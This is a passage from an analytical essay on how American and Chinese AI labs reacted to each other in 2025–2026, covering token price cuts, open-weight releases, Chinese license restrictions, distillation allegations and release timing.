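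Switching to Chinese models can't be the whole explanation, because the corporate spending company Ramp's index, which covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, fell by 48 percent from a peak of $1.22 in late February. Caching and customers choosing smaller American models may explain part of that drop. But the decline is a real change from 2025, when the average price OpenRouter customers paid for output showed no lasting fall.

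Ramp also found that its customers used more tokens in August and September, but their spending on tokens stayed flat. If the same is true elsewhere, the labs' price cuts brought in just enough extra use to replace the revenue they gave up. But Woolf cites figures from the cloud company Vercel, whose customers spent more in total even as their cost per token fell to 43 percent of its April level.

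### The cost of a finished task

A day after the Luna cut, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) that the right measure is the cost of a successful outcome, including failed attempts and the time people spend checking results. The argument suited OpenAI, whose tokens cost more than DeepSeek's, but independent tests partly support it.

Artificial Analysis compared several models at different effort settings, which control how much computation a model may use for an answer. Stenlund (2026) summarizes two of the results in *Priskrig mellan ChatGPT och Anthropic*. Luna at its highest setting performed about as well as DeepSeek's V4 Flash and cost almost twice as much per task. Opus 5 at a medium setting roughly matched K3 at its highest setting in quality and cost.

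The Luna result can be used to estimate what the cut achieved. OpenAI reduced the prices of input, cached input and output by 80 percent each, as the table in *GPT-5.6 API pricing changes* shows. Whatever mixture of tokens a task needs, it therefore cost five times as much before July 30:

- Before the cut: 5 × just under 2 = just under 10 times the cost of V4 Flash
- After the cut: just under 2 times the cost of V4 Flash

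A business might well pay double for an American supplier it trusts with its data, but it would need a much better reason to pay ten times as much. This is some of the best evidence that competition with DeepSeek influenced the size of the cut, because a 20 or 30 percent cut would have left Luna far too expensive to keep such customers.

Anthropic, however, had much less reason to cut Opus 5's price than a comparison with K3's price list would suggest. Its customers could get K3's results at K3's cost per task by choosing a lower effort setting. Opus 5 costs two-thirds more per token than K3, so to match that cost it must have used about 40 percent fewer tokens, leaving aside any difference in caching.

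### Engineering gains and the long-run trend

OpenAI said in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) that its July price cuts passed on savings from making its models cheaper to run. It had used GPT-5.6 Sol to rewrite kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on the chips. This reduced the cost of serving the model by 20 percent. Experiments that Sol designed and ran also made token generation more than 15 percent more efficient.

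These gains are large enough to explain the 20 percent cut to Terra but not the 80 percent cut to Luna. If the two improvements are separate and apply equally to every model, the cost of a token falls to 0.80 / 1.15, or about 70 percent of its earlier level. To cover its costs at one-fifth of the old price, OpenAI would have needed a gross margin of at least 71 percent on Luna at launch. It must have given up a lot of profit or made other savings that it did not describe. Altman seemed relaxed about lower profits, and said in a podcast that OpenAI would have enough usage that "we do not need to be a gigantically high-margin business".

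Engineering alone also does not easily explain the pattern of the cuts. If OpenAI had passed on a saving shared by the whole GPT-5.6 family, the three prices should have fallen by similar proportions, but Luna's fell by 80 percent, Terra's fell by 20 percent and Sol's did not change. OpenAI used some of Sol's gains to offer a faster version at twice the standard price. Efficiency gains made the cuts affordable, but OpenAI chose to favor the customers who could most easily leave.

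The general decline in AI prices is another possible cause. At the fastest measured rate, a thousandfold in two years, prices should fall by

1 − 1000^(−21/730) ≈ 18 percent

in three weeks. Stanford's AI Index gives a slower rate for models as good as GPT-3.5, whose price fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, as PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports. That works out at about 16 percent in three weeks. By this comparison, most of Luna's 80 percent cut had nothing to do with the trend.

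But the two numbers are not strictly comparable, because the trend averages over many companies' launches, while a single lab changes its prices in steps. A lab that cut its price by 80 percent every six months would be roughly in line with the trend over several years, yet each cut would far exceed the 18 percent expected for the three weeks around it. Choosing Luna because its cut was so large widens the contrast further.

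The result also depends on whether Luna's first price was a sensible starting point. OpenAI said that after the cut, Luna matched the leading models of a year earlier at about 6% of their cost per task. At the old price, it would have been 30%. Over a year, the thousandfold trend would predict about 3% and the Stanford trend about 5%. Luna's launch price was therefore well above the trend, and the cut brought it close. The match is only approximate, because OpenAI chose the comparison and measured cost per task, while the trends are based on price per token.

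This makes the Luna cut look more like a correction of too high a launch price than a sudden collapse in prices. The trend had produced many cheap competitors, some of them Chinese, which made it hard to sell a small model at $1 and $6. If so, the reaction mostly affected the timing, since OpenAI would probably have had to lower the price within months but did so in three weeks.

### Why the most capable models kept their prices

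American labs were cutting prices on their mid-range models but not on their top models, according to an industry insider cited by 观察者网. On September 1 Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at $10 and $50, the same as Fable 5. Two days later OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, also at $10 and $50. Sol had cost $5 and $30 when it was OpenAI's leading model, so the price of OpenAI's top model rose during the price war.

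The main reason is that customers of the best models had fewer alternatives. A company that used Luna to sort documents could switch to V4 Flash and hardly notice a difference. K3 came close to the best American models on some benchmarks, but it trailed Fable 5 overall and was less than half as fast. Companies that use AI for their hardest problems also tend to care more about small improvements in quality, because a mistake can cost more than the tokens.

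Labs also gain less from cutting the prices of their top models. After an 80 percent cut, usage must grow fivefold to keep revenue the same. That growth is plausible for bulk work such as reading millions of support messages, which many companies would not do at the old price. It is less plausible for difficult research or programming, and a lab may not have the chips to serve five times the demand for its largest model. Anthropic was already limiting access to Fable 5 because it lacked computing power.

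The July cuts also widened the price gaps within OpenAI's range. Terra had cost two and a half times as much as Luna and now cost ten times as much. Some Terra customers would presumably switch to Luna to save money, so OpenAI must have considered that lost revenue a smaller problem than the risk of losing Luna's customers altogether.

The price war also affected the leading models somewhat. On August 21, OpenAI cut the input price of Sol, then its best model, by 20 percent and the output price by a third. Reuters' *OpenAI Cuts Developer Pricing For Frontier GPT-5.6 Sol Model* (2026) described the cut as coming amid growing competition from Anthropic and Chinese models. But the cut was a promotion, and OpenAI announced Astra 13 days later, so it may have been discounting a model it was about to replace.

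Anthropic gave Fable customers a less visible reduction. It cut the price of cached input from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens, which matters a great deal for programming agents. Take a million tokens, of which 970,000 are cached input, 20,000 are new input and 10,000 are output:

- Fable 5: $0.97 + $0.20 + $0.50 = $1.67
- Fable 5.1: $0.24 + $0.20 + $0.50 = $0.94

The saving is 44 percent, although the two prices customers usually compare have not changed. Anthropic estimated about 25 percent for typical work and up to 45 percent for agents that handle a lot of text. Woolf estimates 70 to 75 percent for programming agents, but he seems to treat the cached share of the tokens as the cached share of the bill.

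By late September, customers could also get nearly the same ability for less than the top price. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 could do most tasks as well as Fable 5.1 at 40 percent of its price for new input and output, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic和OpenAI同日发布低价AI模型，价格战加剧* (2026). GPT-6 Sol disappointed users at first, but a week later OpenAI replaced it with GPT-6.1 Sol, which Woolf found comparable to Astra at a fifth of the price. The labs kept their top prices of $10 and $50, but the extra ability customers got for paying them shrank within weeks of each launch.

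## Releasing open weights because a rival has

A lab can also respond to a rival by publishing a model's weights. This is harder to reverse than a price cut, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. The clearest American example is gpt-oss, a pair of models that OpenAI released in August 2025, probably in large part because of Chinese open models. But Meta was under much the same pressure, and eight months later it kept the weights of its new flagship model closed.

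### What a lab gains and gives up

Open weights can bring users and attention to a little-known lab. Moonshot kept its first Kimi model closed, and the response was so poor that it published the weights of later ones, according to Interconnected, a technology newsletter. Other companies can also host an open model on their own chips. An analyst quoted in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* describes these hosts as extra computing capacity, which is especially useful to Chinese labs because US export controls limit the chips they can buy. Some customers will only use a model they can run themselves because they don't want to send confidential data to another company.

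In return, the lab gives up some of the income from hosting and most of its control over the model, including the ability to watch for misuse, block a user or withdraw a faulty version. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes the effect of withholding a model by assuming that people without access find an adequate substitute at an average rate of λ per year. The chance that they still lack one after t years is e^(−λt), so this is the fraction of the model's usefulness that publication would add for them at that date. The paper's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which give 39 percent and 50 percent after one year.

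If an equally capable Chinese model is already free to download, an American lab achieves little by keeping its own weights private. It also loses less revenue by releasing them, since customers won't pay much for a model when they can get an equally good one for free. One open release can therefore make it easier for another lab to follow. But this applies only if the two models are equally capable at the task in question, and K3's poor results on hacking tests show that models with similar overall scores can differ a lot.

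### How OpenAI came to publish gpt-oss

OpenAI had not published the weights of a large language model since GPT-2 in 2019. Asked about releasing weights during a Reddit session on January 31, 2025, Altman answered, "I personally think we have been on the wrong side of history here." In the same session, he credited R1 with changing OpenAI's mind about showing its models' reasoning.

The headline of AFP's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) linked Altman's remark to DeepSeek. His full answer, which Willison (2025) reproduces, is more guarded and does not mention DeepSeek. Altman said OpenAI was discussing the idea, but some colleagues disagreed and it was not the company's highest priority. According to Pastor's *Faced With the Rise of DeepSeek*, Kevin Weil, the chief product officer, spoke only of opening models that were no longer state of the art.

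On March 31 Altman promised an open model within several months, but he then postponed it twice. On June 11 he moved the release from June to later in the summer because researchers had done something "unexpected and quite amazing", as BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* recounts. A month later, with the launch planned for the following week, he delayed it again for more safety tests. He wrote in a post, quoted by Gizmodo (2025), that published weights "can't be pulled back". The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reports that Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, similarly said the company would not be able to retire this model.

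OpenAI released two open-weight models on August 5. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, runs on a single Nvidia data center chip, and the smaller runs on a laptop. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) reports that at a press briefing, OpenAI called the release a proactive effort to give users what they wanted and declined to compare the models with Chinese ones. Altman was more direct that month, telling reporters that without an American alternative, the world would have built mostly on Chinese open models. "That was a factor in our decision, for sure," he said, according to NDTV, adding that it wasn't the only factor but that it "loomed large".

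### How much Chinese models explain

Altman's August statement is good evidence of a reaction, especially because he went further than OpenAI's official position. But he also had a reason to emphasize China. OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) presented gpt-oss as a way to build the world's AI on "US-led rails" and as support for the White House's AI Action Plan, a pitch that is more persuasive if the alternative is Chinese.

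NDTV names both DeepSeek and Kimi K2 as influences, but K2 cannot have caused the decision because Moonshot released it in July 2025, more than three months after OpenAI had promised an open model. R1 is a much more plausible cause. OpenAI made its promise 70 days after R1, and DIGITIMES notes that it had not publicly committed to openness before DeepSeek emerged. OpenAI also chose to release a reasoning model with open weights, like R1. Interconnected argues that R1 paved the way for it.

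Some experts doubted that DeepSeek was the main reason for OpenAI's plan to release open weights. In *Why OpenAI caved to open-source*, Goldman (2025) quotes Naveen Rao of the data company Databricks, who did not see the plan as a big reaction to DeepSeek. He and Rowan Curran, an analyst at Forrester, both pointed to business customers. OpenAI had little to offer a bank that wanted to keep its data on its own servers, or a manufacturer that wanted AI in machines with no internet connection.

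Rao also thought OpenAI wanted to take influence from Meta, whose Llama models had made it the leading Western publisher of open weights. Altman evidently had Meta in mind, since on the day he announced the open model he mocked a clause in Llama's license that excludes services with more than 700 million monthly users.

Meta had been publishing Llama since 2023 and Google its smaller Gemma models since 2024, yet OpenAI stayed closed, so competition from open American models was apparently not enough to change its approach. In early 2025, DeepSeek's R1 became the first free model to match OpenAI's best released reasoning model on several benchmarks. Most likely, customer demand and rivalry with Meta already favored an open model, and R1 strengthened the case enough for OpenAI to commit to one.

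OpenAI released gpt-oss 197 days after R1, so a search for responses within a week or a month would miss it. Chinese competition may have lengthened the wait. On July 30, 2025, after a month of strong open releases from Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, Willison wondered whether OpenAI was holding its model back until it was clearly better than theirs. OpenAI said the last delay was for safety testing, and no public evidence contradicts that.

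OpenAI also limited what it gave away. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said that it had used only publicly known components in the open models' architecture, so rivals would learn little about its best systems. Two days after releasing those models, OpenAI released GPT-5 as a closed model. It therefore responded to R1 by adding some open models to its range while keeping the best ones closed.

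### Google, Nvidia and Meta

Google and Nvidia both published open weights before R1 came out, so R1 cannot explain why they do it. Google keeps its Gemini models closed and offers Gemma to developers who want to run a smaller model themselves. Nvidia publishes the Nemotron models and has a commercial reason to do so, since people who run open models need chips. In a July 2026 letter, Nvidia and other companies also argued that American leadership in AI depends partly on open models. Chinese competition may still have led both firms to publish more than they otherwise would have.

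Meta moved in the opposite direction on April 8, 2026, when it released Muse Spark, its first reasoning model, without publishing the weights. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from the company's open-source strategy. Fortune (2026) described the model as even more proprietary than its rivals' paid ones, though Meta said it hoped to open future versions. In July, Meta released Muse Spark 1.1, also closed, which Axios described as priced aggressively for developers.

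Meta stopped opening its models, though it would have been the last American lab expected to do so if Chinese openness generally pushed those labs to open theirs. Chinese competition made openness attractive to OpenAI but may have made it less rewarding for Meta, because giving a model away brings much less attention when better models are also free. Willison had already judged by July 2025 that Chinese open models were well ahead of Llama. Meta was also trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, which sold access to their models.

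Meta partly reversed course within months:

- On August 10, 25 days after K3's release, it published Muse Glimmer, a small model that can run on a personal computer. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for lower barriers to American open models so that they could compete better with Chinese ones, according to Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026).
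- On October 15 it published Muse Spark Open, a much larger model with 816 billion parameters, as described by Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*.

Meta had raised the possibility of this reversal in April, before K3, but gave no date, so K3 could still have affected when Meta acted and how large a model it published. Fortune (2026) suggests other motives. Meta's recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic, and openness offered a way to stand out and a political argument for government support. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg also used the occasion to defend distillation. Meta had used that technique to make Glimmer from Muse Spark.

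Whatever the cause, the return of American open models narrowed China's lead. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) estimates that Muse Spark Open and Beam, the first model from the American startup Reflection, cut the gap between the best American and Chinese open models roughly in half. Without those two, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one.

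### Chinese labs add conditions

While some American labs were becoming more open, several Chinese labs were adding restrictions. Moonshot's license for K2 had required only that very large commercial products display the model's name. The K3 license, on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page, also restricts companies that sell access to models. If such a company and its affiliates have total revenue above $20 million over any 12 months, it must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Companies can still use the model internally for free.

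The threshold counts all of a company's revenue, including revenue unrelated to K3. Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026) gives the example that a startup earning $19 million a year selling model access needs no agreement, while a cloud company with $10 billion in revenue may need one as soon as it offers K3. It also cites a Reuters report that Moonshot was seeking up to 30 percent of K3 revenue in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

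Zhipu set no such condition on GLM-5.3 Flash, and other hosts soon undercut its price, which Moonshot was trying to avoid with K3. Seven providers offered K3 on OpenRouter the day Moonshot published its weights, and Willison found that most of them charged the same as Moonshot. The license may not be the only reason, because K3 is so expensive to run that hosts had little room to charge less.

Huxiu compares the terms that Chinese labs set in 2026:

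| Model | Condition on commercial use |
|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 (April) | Prior written permission |
| MiniMax M3 (June) | Separate license if the product earns over $20 million a year |
| Kimi K3 (July) | Agreement for sellers of model access with total revenue over $20 million |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Agreement for sellers of model access or AI work assistants with total revenue over $50 million |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Standard Apache 2.0 license, with no revenue limit |
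| DeepSeek V4 Pro, new version (August) | Standard MIT license, with no revenue limit |
| GLM-5.3 Flash (August) | Standard MIT license, with no revenue limit |

These restrictions do not look like a reaction to American labs. Huxiu likens them to the license changes that MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp made when cloud companies began selling access to their free software. Xinhua's *오픈AI발 가격 경쟁에 중국 LLM도 가세...상용화 역량이 성패 가른다* (2026) presents K3's license as one of several Chinese responses to OpenAI's price cuts, but Moonshot published the license three days before the first of those cuts.

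The new agreements also carry a risk because, as Interconnected points out, the US government could ban a contract with Moonshot more easily than it could ban the use of a freely downloaded file.

### A statistical study of open AI in China

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for a broader pattern with an event study, which compares activity before and after dated events. The four events were the US CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 and the US export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

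Jin and colleagues counted how often people on GitHub, a site for sharing code, copied a project into their own accounts in the weeks around each event. For projects related to language models, weekly copies rose by 0.143 per project in the series they associate with China and by 0.012 in the American one. They also looked at other kinds of software to check whether Chinese developers had become more active in general. The difference between the countries was largest around the export controls, which they consider consistent with chip restrictions leading Chinese developers to favor models they could run and adapt themselves.

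They distinguish the countries only by time of day, which is crude. They assign activity in hours 0 to 17 to China and the rest to the United States. GitHub's public records use Universal Time, so the Chinese series would cover 18 hours a day, including the European working day and the morning in New York. If copying rose by the same amount in every hour, the Chinese increase would be three times the American one. The actual ratio is about 12, so the method probably does not explain the whole result, but some of the "Chinese" activity may well have been European.

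The week before the October 2022 controls also largely coincided with China's National Day holiday, so some increase afterward would have been normal. The comparison with other software should correct for part of the holiday effect, but the 0.143 and 0.012 figures do not include that correction. Chinese policy had encouraged open innovation since 2015, so the controls at most strengthened an existing trend.

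The study uses government policies as its events and measures what developers copy, so it cannot show whether labs in either country publish weights because labs in the other do. It does show that Chinese models reach American users. Developers in both countries initially adopted DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 3 at similar rates, and researchers at American companies mention Chinese models in their papers.

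A direct test would be to check whether American labs published more weights, or better models, after major Chinese open releases than their earlier record would predict. But there are still so few major American open releases that the result would depend heavily on individual cases such as gpt-oss.

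## How Chinese labs respond to American releases

An American release can pressure a Chinese lab to launch its own model sooner or charge less for it. The lab can also learn from the release, which may show that a technique works, set a score to beat or provide text to train on. Either effect can change when a Chinese model comes out, so either can be a reaction. The evidence that Chinese labs learn from American releases is much better than the evidence that they rush their own launches in response, and they have hardly responded to American price cuts.

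### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024. Three Chinese labs showed their own reasoning models in the second half of November, and two of those labs released stronger ones on the same day in January.

| Date | Lab | Model | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 16, 2024 | Moonshot | k0-math | 65 |
| November 20, 2024 | DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | 69 |
| November 28, 2024 | Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | 77 |
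| January 20, 2025 | DeepSeek | R1 | 130 |
| January 20, 2025 | Moonshot | Kimi k1.5 | 130 |

The three labs probably did not release their models within two weeks of each other by chance. Moonshot compared k0-math with o1-mini and o1-preview. But OpenAI had published little about how o1 worked and hid most of its intermediate steps. Competitors mainly learned that reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and earns rewards for good results, could produce long and useful chains of reasoning.

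Knowing which method works can alone save a lot of time. Suppose a lab has five plausible ways to improve its models, only one of them works, and each takes two months to test. If the lab tries them in random order, it will need three attempts on average, or six months, while a lab that already knows which one works needs two months.

OpenAI's o1 seems to have convinced Moonshot that an idea it already had was worth paying for. Flood Sung, a researcher who worked on Moonshot's k1.5, wrote on the Chinese forum Zhihu in January 2025 that one of the company's founders had found long chains of reasoning to be effective more than a year earlier. Moonshot had not made them a priority, mainly because of the cost, and o1 made Sung rethink that choice.

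DeepSeek also had some of the pieces already. In February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, it had published the training algorithm that it later used for R1, called group relative policy optimization. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, explain how it works. The model writes 16 answers to a problem, and a program gives each one a reward r, mostly for whether it is correct. The algorithm then scores each answer against the others:

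(r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If four of the 16 answers earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answers score about 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58, and training makes answers like the correct ones more likely. With this method, an experimental version called R1-Zero improved from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on AIME, an American mathematics competition. This stage doesn't require text from o1, because the model learns from its own attempts.

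R1's reinforcement learning was also cheap, at about $294,000 in computing costs according to Taboga, compared with $5.6 million for the base model. Both are DeepSeek's own figures, and the larger one leaves out earlier research and experiments. Still, a lab that already had a good base model could follow o1 within months without training a new one.

DeepSeek built the full R1 on V3, a new base model it had released only 25 days before R1. R1-Lite-Preview had fewer parameters and a different base, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*. R1's release date therefore probably depended more on when V3 was ready than on anything OpenAI did that winter.

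### Why the labs released when they did

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that Chinese AI could not remain a follower forever, and that the real gap with the United States was between originality and imitation. He also denied that DeepSeek had cut its prices that May to win users, saying that its costs had fallen and that he thought AI should be affordable. Founders have an interest in appearing original, but the algorithm DeepSeek had published that February gives his account some support.

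The interview took place two months before the release of o1-preview, so it cannot show what Liang thought of OpenAI's model. But the first version of the R1 paper shows that DeepSeek openly treated o1 as a target. In it, Guo and colleagues credited o1 with being the first model to get better results by lengthening its chain of reasoning, and they used o1 as their main standard of comparison.

Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot is known to have cited an American release as its reason for launching a model on January 20. OpenAI had previewed o3 a month earlier, which may have added urgency. But the Lunar New Year fell on January 29, and Chinese companies have reason to finish a launch before staff go on holiday. Liang also attended a meeting with China's premier, Li Qiang, on the day R1 came out. The holiday would explain why two labs released models in the same week, but not why they chose the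 same day.

### The distillation allegations

American labs have also accused Chinese ones of training on their models' answers. In the first major dispute, over R1, the press reported in January 2025 that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of using their models' outputs. DeepSeek later told the reviewers of its *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

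One of those reviewers, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, could not be completely sure that DeepSeek's denial was true. But results from other labs that had tried to reproduce DeepSeek's method persuaded him that it was probably good enough to work without OpenAI's examples. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found the denial about as convincing as a publication could make it.

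The denial does not rule out indirect copying. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages used to train V3's base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though they say DeepSeek did not add any on purpose. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* explains that reinforcement learning works best if the base model already has the right answer among its likely guesses, and V3 could have gained some of its skill at guessing from the OpenAI-written answers.

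The allegations of 2026 are much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on February 23, accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic accused Alibaba of a further 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, an average of about 640,000 a day.

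On July 22, six days after K3's release, White House science and technology director Michael Kratsios wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable for K3 (quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026).

No court has ruled on these allegations. Anthropic based its attributions largely on records from its own service, which outsiders cannot check. It also used the allegations to argue for export controls on chips. Alibaba did not immediately comment, and Moonshot has not confirmed that material from Claude went into K3. China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations baseless in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) and said that many American companies distill Chinese models.

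The ministry also said the accusers had ignored the "extremely short interval" between American and Chinese releases. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that K3 is simply a copy of Fable. Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before K3, and the US government had it withdrawn for part of that time. Moonshot could not have trained a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from scratch in five weeks. It could still have used Fable's answers in the final stages of training, or learned from older Claude models earlier.

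According to Anthropic, MiniMax was still collecting training material when Anthropic released a new Claude model, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model. If this is accurate, it is the quickest known Chinese response to an American release. But a change in what MiniMax trained on does not show that it changed the date, price or openness of its own model. A better source of training text could even delay a release if the lab spends longer using it.

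### How much copied answers can help

People who study Chinese labs disagree about how much these labs depend on distillation. Anthropic says their progress relies "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, is more doubtful in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimates that the exchanges attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, which is enough to improve a model noticeably. The comparable training set for Olmo 3, an open American model he worked on, had about 20 billion.

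DeepSeek is the most famous of the three labs, but the case against it involves by far the fewest exchanges. At the same rates, its 150,000 exchanges would come to between 1.5 and 3.75 billion tokens. Lambert expected them to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model.

The main technical objection to copying is that a model that only imitates recovers poorly from its own errors, which gave it a 63 percent chance of failure in the earlier example of a 100-step task. Now suppose that a model trained by reinforcement learning makes errors equally often, at 1 percent of steps, but corrects 90 percent of them. The chance of at least one uncorrected error is then

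1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.1)^100 ≈ 10 percent.

Most of the advantage comes from recovery, and a model has to practice that on its own mistakes. As Interconnects points out, this practice also uses most of the compute in reinforcement learning, and another model's answers cannot replace it. A lab can still use a stronger model's answers to prepare its own model for reinforcement learning. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) describes them as an efficient way to get a model started on reasoning, but denies that they are the main reason for Chinese progress.

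K3's performance is hard to explain if Moonshot mostly copied Claude. Anthropic says that Moonshot's questions to Claude focused on programming, tool use and multi-step work, and K3 did very well in these areas. It came second to Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a test of long business projects. Imitation may work better on long tasks than the theory predicts, or Moonshot may have developed much of this ability through its own training. The second seems more likely, because published research shows that Chinese labs are good at reinforcement learning.

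According to Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, some Chinese labs would probably fall behind for a while if American labs stopped distillation completely. Independent labs would be hurt most, since large companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have plenty of their own data. If that is right, American releases lead to some Chinese models coming out sooner, but Chinese labs would keep releasing models without them.

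### When American services left China

The clearest Chinese reactions followed the withdrawal of American services. In late June 2024, OpenAI told developers in China that it would block their access to its API from July 9. Within about a day, Chinese companies were competing for these customers:

- Zhipu offered 150 million free tokens and help with moving to its models.
- Baidu offered free use of its ERNIE 3.5 model on the same scale as a customer's previous use of OpenAI.
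- Alibaba offered 22 million free tokens and help with the move.

There is little doubt that OpenAI's announcement prompted the offers, because the companies addressed them to OpenAI's users. Chinese labs were already in a price war and might have given away tokens anyway, but they would not have tied the amount to a customer's use of OpenAI.

Much the same happened on September 5, 2025, when Anthropic extended its restrictions to companies more than half owned by entities in China, wherever they operate. Zhipu quickly announced a plan to help Claude users switch to its service, offering 20 million free tokens and a programming subscription advertised at one-seventh of Claude's price. Anthropic had already barred the use of Claude in China, citing "legal, regulatory, and security risks" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026).

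Some people who lose access to an American model switch to another American model rather than a Chinese one. Liu describes a video creator in Chengdu who used Claude through a VPN and paid for it through an intermediary. When Anthropic blocked his latest account, he switched to OpenAI's programming tool. Free tokens matter less to customers like him, who will go to some trouble to use the most capable model.

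The withdrawals also make American price cuts less of a threat to Chinese labs. A business in Shanghai cannot easily buy GPT-5.6 Luna, so a cheaper Luna takes few domestic customers from Chinese labs. The labs could still lose customers abroad.

### After OpenAI's price cut of July 2026

Chinese labs did not rush to match OpenAI's 80 percent price cut on Luna on July 30, 2026. DeepSeek left V4 Flash's price unchanged and had little reason to lower it, because Luna still cost more.

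DeepSeek did change its prices two weeks later. On August 13 it announced that tokens would cost half as much outside peak hours, which it set at 9 a.m. to noon and 2 p.m. to 6 p.m. in Beijing. Xinhua presents this as one of the ways in which Chinese labs adjusted to OpenAI's cut. The peak lasts seven hours a day, so a customer who used the service evenly around the clock would pay, as a share of the peak price,

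(7 × 1 + 17 × 0.5) / 24 ≈ 65 percent.

American customers do better than that, because their working day is off-peak. In summer, 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. in New York is 9 p.m. to 5 a.m. in Beijing. A lab that wanted to keep American customers after OpenAI's cut might well choose such a scheme.

But a lab would also do this if its servers were full during the Chinese working day and partly idle at night. DeepSeek had used the same approach before, offering discounts of up to 75 percent during the Chinese night from February to September 2025. It sets its prices to recover the cost of its servers quickly, so it has a strong incentive to keep them busy at all hours. OpenAI's cut may have influenced when DeepSeek brought the scheme back, but the shortage of daytime capacity better explains the scheme's design.

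### Why K3 came out on July 16

K3's release date fits China's political calendar better than it fits any American release. Moonshot released the model on July 16, 2026, the day before Xi Jinping opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. O'Brien (2026), in *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise*, thought the timing was probably not a coincidence.

An American release could also explain the timing, because OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 a week earlier. But this is weak evidence, because Anthropic and OpenAI were releasing models so often. Of the 37 days from June 10 to July 16, 21 fell within a week after the release of Fable 5, Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6. A Chinese model released on a random day in that period would have had a 57 percent chance of looking like a response to one of them. By contrast, a random day in June or July had about a 3 percent chance of being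 the conference's opening day or the day before.

This comparison makes the conference theory look somewhat stronger than it is, since people could have connected the launch with other events after the fact. The theory does have a precedent, as Zhipu released GLM-4.5 on July 28, 2025, during that year's conference. A lab that wants attention from officials, investors and the press has good reason to launch during the conference.

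Moonshot had other reasons to want attention. It was seeking $2 billion from investors at a valuation of about $30 billion before a possible Hong Kong listing, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). The same article says that Chinese labs were speeding up their releases after the success of Zhipu's GLM-5.2, so the trigger was a Chinese model rather than an American one.

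A fixed event can also delay a release. If K3 was ready in early July, Moonshot may have held it back for the conference. If K3 needed more work, Moonshot may have cut that work short to meet the conference date, which could help explain why it ran out of computing power for new subscribers within days. It is impossible to tell which happened without the company's internal schedule.

K3's launch date probably had more to do with Shanghai than with American releases, but Moonshot still presented the newest American models as the standard to reach. It compared K3 with Fable 5 and with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been on general release for only a week.

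### How the two directions differ

Chinese labs have learned from American models and aimed to match them, but they have rarely changed prices in response. American labs, by contrast, have changed prices and published weights partly because of Chinese models. In Richardson's equations, a race cannot escalate if either side ignores the other. Chinese labs nearly ignore American prices, so the price cuts of 2026 were mostly a one-way reaction rather than a cycle.

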